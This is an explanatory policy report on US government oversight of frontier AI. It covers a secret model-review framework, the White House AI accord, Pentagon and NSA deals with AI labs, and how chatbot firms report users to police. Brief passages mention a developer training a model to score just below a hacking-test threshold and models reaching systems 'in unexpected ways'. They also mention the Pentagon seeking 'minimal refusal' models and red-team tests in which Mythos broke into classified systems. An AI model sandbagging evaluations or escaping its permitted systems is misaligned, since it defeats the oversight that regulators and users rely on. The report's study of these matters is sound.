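One reason is that a company can hold back a closed model, or cut off a customer who misuses it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The review also depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers have little reason to seek its favor. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two strong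 Chinese open models, and that limits on their use were a separate fight. The administration had previously considered trade restrictions on Chinese models and an official warning against using them.

Still, officials review American closed models but not the open Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, said the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

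American companies that publish their models' weights are unsure whether the exemption helps them. They face fewer obstacles than their closed rivals, but careful customers may prefer reviewed closed models if the government's review comes to look like a seal of approval. Some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

### Why keep the framework secret?

The administration has given little explanation for keeping the framework private beyond the official's remark to Axios that it need not broadcast unclassified rules to everyone. The White House declined to comment to Axios the next day. It also did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons, according to *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Forlini could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' input, or something else.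 People familiar with the August 4 meeting told Semafor that officials also planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a published description of how the government stores unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal one. These arguments support secrecy about the benchmark, which the order already classifies, and about security arrangements. They don't support withholding which kinds of model are covered, which agencies take part, or what the government may do with a model once the review ends.

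Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that the framework, as a rulebook for keeping the public safe, can't work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, made a similar complaint. He called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

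Thierer's charge is hard to reconcile with the clause that rules out licensing, unless companies feel they can't refuse. Because the text is unpublished, it is harder to tell whether they do. If the framework described what happens to a developer that declines, or made clear that nothing happens, outsiders could test his claim. Semafor's sources said smaller developers may stay out of the review because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

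Representative Lori Trahan objected to who was in charge, arguing that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of a bill to put it in one. Publishing the framework would not satisfy her, because the NSA's director would still make the key decision using a secret test.

On September 9, a group of 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, and included Thierer's institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories accepted that the government might withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operating details made public, partly so that members of Congress could see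 them while writing AI laws. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies could help those companies shape the market and their own regulation.

The letter did not change the policy that autumn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) found the same in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13. Conner's unanswered questions included who had seen the text and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question had practical importance for foreign officials, since American officials had interrupted British testing in September without publishing any rule on the subject.

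### The September accord

The administration handled its next agreement with the industry much more openly. On September 29, Trump met the heads of leading companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign. Hours before the event, the text was still unavailable, and Gold and Talcott (2026) asked in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* how anyone would enforce it. Trump then posted the text on Truth Social.

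The document fills one page and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu thought it amounted to telling the companies to police themselves. The text also mentions future "laws or regulations", so the government kept open the possibility of stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

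The accord addressed the break-ins more directly than the framework had, because it dealt with what companies do with their models before release. The framework lets the government examine a model, while the accord calls for companies to examine their own and hire outsiders to help. Under the accord, the government's role is to ask whether they have done so.

That job went to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced on October 4 that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report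 is due at the beginning of February 2027. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, so the companies' main contact on safety is now a senior intelligence official. The order similarly gives the NSA a role. The accord does not require the companies to give Clayton a model. But conversations about a company's internal controls can reveal weaknesses in them, much as tests of its safeguards can.

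### The December and January deadlines

The accord set no deadlines, but task force members and the signers agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, was listed in xAI's place for the meeting. An unnamed official disclosed the deadlines, and the White House published a statement on X that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

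By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. The White House wants those controls to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

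The public can therefore read the accord, the list of signers and the deadlines. It can also check whether a company has announced a plan or named an auditor, which is more than it can check about the framework. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an audit firm that won't start work until spring, and outsiders would learn the findings only if the company or the government published them.

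Besides discussing the accord, officials and company representatives at the meeting repeated the government's view that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House published that conclusion, but the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post does not include the evidence for it.

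## What do military and intelligence agencies get for their own use?

Security agencies test AI models, but they also want them for their own work, such as sorting intelligence, planning operations and finding weaknesses in networks. They usually sign contracts to get them. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon reached agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a FOIA lawsuit.

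The $200 million was a ceiling on OpenAI's deal, an "other transaction agreement" that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon initially set aside only $1.9 million, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The contract database HigherGov lists the deal's potential value as just under $2 million even after an extension to June 2027, though the database may not include later classified work.

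The Pentagon wanted access to the companies' staff as well as their software. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, asked the Pentagon's AI office how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding them contracts. The office did not fully answer, but an official wrote that the contracts would let the department use "the technology and talent at these companies".

### What the contracts created besides a product

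Under an "information sharing" provision, all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, current and likely future uses, and where they expect the technology to go. They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's own strategy for adopting AI, so they would be advising their customer on what it needs. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings would be classified.

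In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The military can therefore influence what a company builds before there is a product to buy.

The companies also agreed to give seminars and join tabletop exercises, in which participants work through an imagined crisis. In "risk forecasting" sessions, they would help the Pentagon understand the dangers of their next models and "avoid strategic surprise". This gave the Pentagon a way to hear about unreleased models almost a year before Executive Order 14409 set up the government's review. Neither that review's hacking threshold nor its 30-day limit is known to apply to these sessions.

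When OpenAI launched its government business in June 2025, it similarly offered officials "insight into what's coming next", along with hands-on support and, for a few customers, custom models for national security (OpenAI, 2025).

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting on the dangers of their own products and would rather rely on independent assessments. The Pentagon could use both company forecasts and independent assessments, but only the companies know what they plan to release next.

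### Informal access inside a formal document

Either side can enforce contracts like these, but only as written. A company that has promised a briefing has to hold one, but its staff mostly decide how much to reveal.

Suppose an officer at a tabletop exercise asks how soon the company's next model will be able to plan a cyberattack by itself. The company's engineer could answer from published research or describe an internal test from the week before. Either answer would satisfy a duty to discuss future trends, so the Pentagon has no legal claim to hear about the internal test. If the engineer describes it anyway, the military has received informal access at a meeting that a contract required. The conversation would not appear in the access logs or test plans of the government's testing programs.

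Placing engineers with military units creates many more such occasions. Under an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to embed engineers in the military to help staff set up and use its AI. The engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. OpenAI has since given similar help abroad. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that the company helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents during an exercise in November 2026.

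The phone company analysts who worked inside the FBI after 2001 also worked under contracts, and the FBI gradually stopped following the procedures that the contracts assumed. Unlike the analysts, who supplied customers' records, OpenAI's engineers are valuable because they know how the model works and how to change its behavior.

OpenAI presents its staff as a safeguard because an engineer on site may notice a forbidden use. That is plausible, but the engineer is also there to make the tool useful to the unit, and may be unable to describe troubling classified work to colleagues who lack clearances. The February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" that might explain who monitors whom, but the government blacked out all of its text. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, though it was still waiting for their contracts for classified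 networks.

A supplier without people on site may know very little about how an agency uses its tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran.

### OpenAI's red lines

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks hours after the administration broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day it published extracts and an explanation, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. The company listed three red lines:

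- no mass surveillance inside the United States;
- no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons;
- no automated high-stakes decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

The published contract wording is looser. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but adds limits. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department dropped human control requirements from its policy, this limit might shrink.

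OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), saying that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent such changes. The published text favors Jain's view because it gives a precise date for only one of the policies it cites, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The years attached to the statutes are just part of their names. The unpublished parts may be clearer.

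Jain also pointed out that AI could turn agencies' lawful purchases from data brokers into something close to mass surveillance. On March 2, after users and employees had protested, OpenAI announced additional wording in which the Pentagon agreed not to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans at home, and agreed that this rules out deliberately tracking them with purchased data. This is a gain, because the law alone does not forbid such tracking.

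The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". For years, officials have described their collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners, so the new wording might not cover messages gathered that way. EFF also asked who would decide what counts as "unconstrained" monitoring, which another clause prohibits.

### Is the NSA excluded?

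According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the company's services under this contract, and that serving them would require a new agreement. An OpenAI researcher, giving a personal view in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, welcomed the exclusion because those agencies do the most sensitive work. The researcher added that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any change publicly, which the telegraph and phone companies never did for their customers.

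The boundary is hard to draw, though. American law distinguishes military operations, under Title 10 of the US Code, from intelligence work and covert action, mostly under Title 50. Nolan reported that a senior OpenAI official had said the contract did not cover Title 50 work. But the Defense Intelligence Agency works under both titles, and analyzing data about foreigners can look much the same under either.

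Another example is US Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking. It normally shares a commander with the NSA, but it is a combatant command, so an exclusion for intelligence agencies would not obviously apply to it. Cyber Command had already awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $3.5 million for "AI platform training" in October 2025, according to HigherGov.

OpenAI argues that its technical controls matter as much as the contract's wording. The Pentagon reaches the models through the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the trained refusals, filters and monitoring programs around a model. The company can also end the contract if the government breaks it. The OpenAI researcher made the good point that a monitor can detect mass surveillance without catching every query, because there would be so many. It would be much less likely to notice an analyst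 investigating a handful of people.

In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*. He was a competitor who had just lost the work, but he had also turned down money over the same issue.

### Who can change a model's refusals?

Refusals are the safety measure that military users are most likely to notice. The consumer version of ChatGPT won't help rank targets for drone strikes. A unit that handles explosives or plans attacks could find such a model nearly useless, so some adjustment is to be expected. The main questions are how far refusals are adjusted and who decides.

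The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a clause from one version of OpenAI's contract. Under the clause, the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

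Despite the denials, some evidence suggests that OpenAI agreed to this version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government had signed a paper accepting a version with the same number. But a draft and a final text could share a number, and the denials are specific. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. The later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, which the government redacted entirely. Neither side has released a complete final text.

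OpenAI has said that it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. A model with guardrails and safety training could still refuse much less often than the public version.

Google reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters for classified work when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it decides such matters itself. If the report about Google is right, the Pentagon could have the model's behavior changed by asking Google's staff, possibly without a new contract that a journalist could request. xAI had agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model for "all lawful uses" on classified systems.

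Even Anthropic, which held out for stricter limits, adjusted its models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites a report in The Verge that the Claude models made for government have "looser guardrails". Anthropic publishes the constitution that describes how its ordinary models should behave, but not the modified versions for government use.

### How the NSA came to use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 organizations, mostly so they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic named only 12 of them, and on April 19 Axios reported that the NSA was one of the unnamed organizations.

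The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then trying to cut Anthropic off. It had labeled the company a supply chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of government work. Three days earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was still discussing how the government might use the model. So the NSA appears to have been using the model before officials had settled terms for the rest of the government.

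Axios also reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's staff links to GCHQ had only suggested that such a route might exist. In this case, a civilian testing body had reportedly let intelligence staff use an unreleased model's abilities.

The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later personally authorized the NSA's use of Mythos, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Officials approved it because Mythos could run on older chips, and the agencies' classified networks did not have enough of Nvidia's newest ones to run current models from OpenAI and others. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that the White House also approved a $9 billion request for new computing capacity, which Congress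 still had to pass, and moved $800 million from other budgets in the meantime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment", DW reported.

According to the same *Times* report, a contract then nearing completion would bar the model from processing Americans' data. The contract would not include the "any lawful use" language that had ended the Pentagon talks, and the White House hoped to use it as a template for other companies. The limit is easier to understand than OpenAI's because it depends on whose data the model handles rather than on anyone's intentions. But an agency that breaks into a foreign network can't always know in advance whose data it will find there.

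### From defense to offense?

In early June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos. Several outlets repeated the story with different emphasis. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* described the agency as already using the model in offensive operations, which Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) called unconfirmed. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) made the narrower claim that the engineers were there to help with offensive work. It cited two people familiar with the arrangement who said that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

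All these accounts rest on one newspaper's anonymous sources, and none makes clear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model. The safest reading is that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive use with Anthropic's help, and may have gone further.

Even that would be a change of purpose. Anthropic had said it was keeping Mythos from the public because its offensive abilities were dangerous, and it had presented Glasswing as help for defenders. It isn't known whether the company agreed to offensive use under Glasswing, under the new contract or in some other way. If the NSA runs a copy of Mythos on its own classified network, Anthropic's engineers may also be the company's only way to see what the agency does with it.

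### Why parts of the NSA lost access in June

Later that month the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and the company withdrew both. On June 19, some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributed the loss to the export controls, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

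A US official gave a second explanation to the defense editor of *The Economist*, who relayed it on X. The official said the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing and no longer had access. Senator Mark Warner had said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the official, Warner had misunderstood a description of the red teams' authorized tests.

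A third explanation, the supply chain dispute, appeared only in a headline. Nextgov/FCW, Defense One's sister site, published the same story as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The supply chain label is the least convincing cause, because it had been in place for months while the NSA used the model.

The first two explanations could both be true. If the NSA had more than one arrangement with Anthropic, the export controls could have ended its access through Glasswing but not its older access, which would explain why only parts of the agency were affected. This would also mean that one part of the government had accidentally interrupted another's work, perhaps because few officials knew what the NSA's access depended on.

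The interruption was short for some users. By June 27 the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organizations (Moon 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Two days later, Fable 5 was still restricted (Edwards 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*). On July 1 the Commerce Department was reportedly preparing to lift the controls on both models (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). It is unclear whether or when the NSA's red teams got Mythos back.

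### Help and people moving the other way

AI companies also get help from the NSA, according to an agency statement that Lotz (2026) published on December 8 in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against this while also "advancing research that improves national security". It denied reports that it was slowing AI down.

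The companies have good reason to accept, since few organizations know more than the NSA about how foreign intelligence services work. In a June memo, President Trump had also told agencies to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries and called for deeper partnerships with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

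But to protect a company's models, the NSA would probably have to learn where the company keeps them, who can reach them and how its defenses work. It might also learn about unreleased research. The statement includes no company names and no rules on what the agency may do with this knowledge. Google faced the same uncertainty when it sought the NSA's help after the Chinese break-in of 2010. The agency advising the AI companies on security is also a customer for their models and decides which ones need review.

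Former intelligence officials also take advisory and board roles at AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became a member of its safety and security committee, which advises the board on those matters. Anthropic formed a national security advisory council in 2025 that includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Companies recruit such people partly for their judgment of foreign threats, and there is no public evidence that either man has passed on an agency's request for access.

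In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on technology. Federal law bars officers from official work that affects their own finances, so an OpenAI executive should not advise the Army on buying OpenAI's products. Conversations are much harder to police. A reserve officer who knows what a company will release next year can give commanders a general idea of what to expect, and can return to the company knowing what the commanders want.

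## How can AI conversations reach the authorities without a court order?

A chatbot developer can report a user's conversation to the police on its own initiative, or hand over data when officers ask for it in an emergency. In both cases the developer decides, without review by a judge. Federal law requires a report only when a company finds child sexual abuse material. The company must then notify the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes such reports to the police.

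### From a flagged message to a call to the police

Software screens the conversations first because employees couldn't read the chats of hundreds of millions of people. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize particular kinds of rule-breaking as a conversation happens. An employee then reads what the software flags.

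OpenAI described how it reviews flagged conversations in a blog post quoted by Futurism, a technology news site. A small team trained on the company's usage policies reads the conversations and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer" the case to law enforcement, but doesn't have to. Futurism asked how the company would work out where a user was, and how it would spot someone impersonating another person to send the police to that person's home.

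The companies don't always contact the same agency. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, in which OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. The FBI told the local police, who identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

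In a San Francisco case the same month, Anthropic reported a user directly to the city police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic would not show officers the messages, citing its internal policy, according to Daniel Boguslaw in *The American Prospect*. The man said he had been joking. If Anthropic thought an attack was imminent, it waited a long time to call the police. He wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon, and the company called at nine the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

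Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its threshold for reporting a conversation to the authorities. OpenAI gives its general test, but not the criteria behind it or the point at which its software passes a chat to a person. Brinsa found no public description of who at Anthropic decides, how fast, or by what standard.

Both companies have published separate policies on government requests for data. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for the contents of chats, and a subpoena or other legal process for account records. An officer who wants data in an emergency must describe the danger, explain why there is no time for legal process and show how the data would help. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, but may withhold notice in an emergency. Anthropic has a similar rule, with an exception for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death.

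Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, according to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic added that wording in July 2026. The same update narrowed one ground for sharing and added another, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The old policy let Anthropic give data to regulators at their request or to help their investigations, while the new one refers to "enforceable" requests. But the new policy also lists preventing illegal activity as a reason to share. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic told users only that it had "added clarity" about sharing.

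### Tumbler Ridge: the report OpenAI didn't make

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed at least eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities" and had not told the police. The company confirmed this after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

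Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, the company explained its actions in a letter from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). Its automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

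The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Under the looser criteria, a conversation can justify a report even if the user doesn't mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She dated that change to "several months ago", which was probably before the killings. Global News asked exactly when the company had made its changes but got no answer. If the new criteria were in force by the autumn of 2025, OpenAI could have used them to review the accounts it had already banned. Solomon later said that the company would now do this and send any qualifying cases to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In BetaKit's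 *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a spokesperson did not confirm this.

The pledges that clearly came after the attack were narrower. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. It also agreed to work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria.

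Outsiders can't yet judge the decision because the messages the reviewers read are not public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). In November, a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (summarized in Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). Nobody knows whether the police would have prevented the killings if OpenAI had called them in June.

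British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify law enforcement (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). Its attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist would rather companies disclose how they decide whether to report someone than report more people. The legal clinic CIPPIC noted that restricting who may use chatbots would still not settle what a company must do when it detects an alarming conversation.

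### Florida: a report that led to an arrest

Early on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's system flagged the messages, and a review team read them because of their severity and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home. She told them she used AI like a "diary".

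Prosecutors charged her on September 30 under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, and the court set her arraignment for November 2. The charge is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026) with a maximum sentence of 15 years (IBTimes UK, *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years*, 2026). Anthropic has not commented on the case, so the account of its review comes from investigators. It is unclear whether the company sent the text of the messages with its first report or later.

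The Florida statute applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A threat written in a diary isn't sent to anyone, and most people don't think of a chatbot's developer as a reader. The prosecution could therefore depend on whether the company's monitoring made a private outburst a threat that someone else could see.

This case shows the danger of over-reporting, although Anthropic may have been right to call the police. A person who names a target and then mentions a new gun is more alarming than most angry users, and the company had no way to check whether the gun existed. But a police visit and a conversation would also have dealt with an emergency, and the woman now faces a possible prison sentence for what she typed to an AI. A developer that refers a user to the police has no say in whether prosecutors bring charges.

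Developers have more to fear from staying silent than from reporting a user. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not reporting someone, while American law protects a company that discloses data in good-faith reliance on the emergency exception. Companies also have their own interests in some of these cases. Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that it follows people it finds worrying through a "person-of-interest process", and its security staff were already tracking several of those it reported to the police, according to Boguslaw. In the San Francisco case, the company that made the report was also the target of the threat.

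### What the emergency exception allows

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act lets a provider make an emergency disclosure only if it believes in good faith that the danger requires disclosure "without delay". The danger no longer has to be immediate, as it did when the FBI was using exigent letters to get phone records, so OpenAI's requirement of an "imminent" threat was mostly its own choice. If its reviewers had honestly believed in June 2025 that lives were in danger, American law would have let them alert American officials.

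The exception covers only the messages in a user's history that relate to the emergency, and only disclosures to American federal, state and local bodies. On its face, it does not let a company send a user's messages directly to Canadian police. The company would need another basis, such as the user's consent, or would have to go through the FBI.

The Act defines a message's contents to include its "substance, purport, or meaning". When Anthropic told the San Francisco police what the man had written, it probably disclosed contents, even though it did not hand over the transcript.

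All this assumes that the Act covers AI developers, which is uncertain. Congress wrote it in 1986 for two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets its users send and receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as firms that rented out time on large computers did then.

A chatbot looks most like the second kind, a remote computing service, because it processes a customer's text on distant machines. But the Act protects the contents only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and has no authority to look at them for other purposes. Developers often reserve that authority. Anthropic's privacy policy says it may use consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out, and may use chats flagged for safety review even if they do. Flagged chats, which are the most likely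 to reach the police, are therefore among those with the weakest claim to protection.

Email is also an imperfect comparison because an email company carries messages between other people, while a chatbot user writes to the company's own system. A federal court in New York ruled in 2005 that operating a website for customers did not make the airline JetBlue an electronic communication service. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so a developer could argue that it is the recipient and may give that consent.

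OpenAI and Anthropic both behave as if the Stored Communications Act applies to them. They refer to it in their rules on preserving data, and OpenAI demands a warrant, as courts do for email. If a court decided that the Act did not apply, the companies could give the police any chat they liked, even without an emergency, limited mainly by their own privacy policies and consumer protection law. If the Act does apply, Anthropic could not use its emergency exception to report a threat to property alone. It would have to use another exception or argue that users consented when they accepted its policy.

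### Section 702 and AI developers

Section 702, under which the government collects foreigners' messages, defines a provider more broadly and includes both kinds of business in the 1986 Act. In April 2024 Congress added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Congress made the change after the surveillance court ruled that the old wording did not cover one company, reportedly a data center operator.

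The Justice Department promised senators that it would use the addition only for the type of company in that case, but the statute does not include that promise. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed warrantless surveillance, warned that the text could cover a huge range of businesses.

An AI developer that keeps users' conversations on servers it runs or rents very likely fits the new wording, and perhaps the old wording too. The government could then direct it to hand over the chats of a chosen foreigner abroad. Such a directive would collect fewer Americans' communications than one for email, because a chat usually has only one human participant. The exceptions are AI agents connected to users' inboxes and chats where users paste in other people's messages.

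Existing directives remained in effect after section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but it is less clear whether officials could now serve a developer with its first. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic may say whether it has received a directive, except by reporting in the broad numerical ranges that the law allows.

### When does a company's scanning become a government search?

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, not private companies, as the Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). Anthropic can therefore read its users' chats and tell the police about them without a warrant. This rule has two relevant limits.

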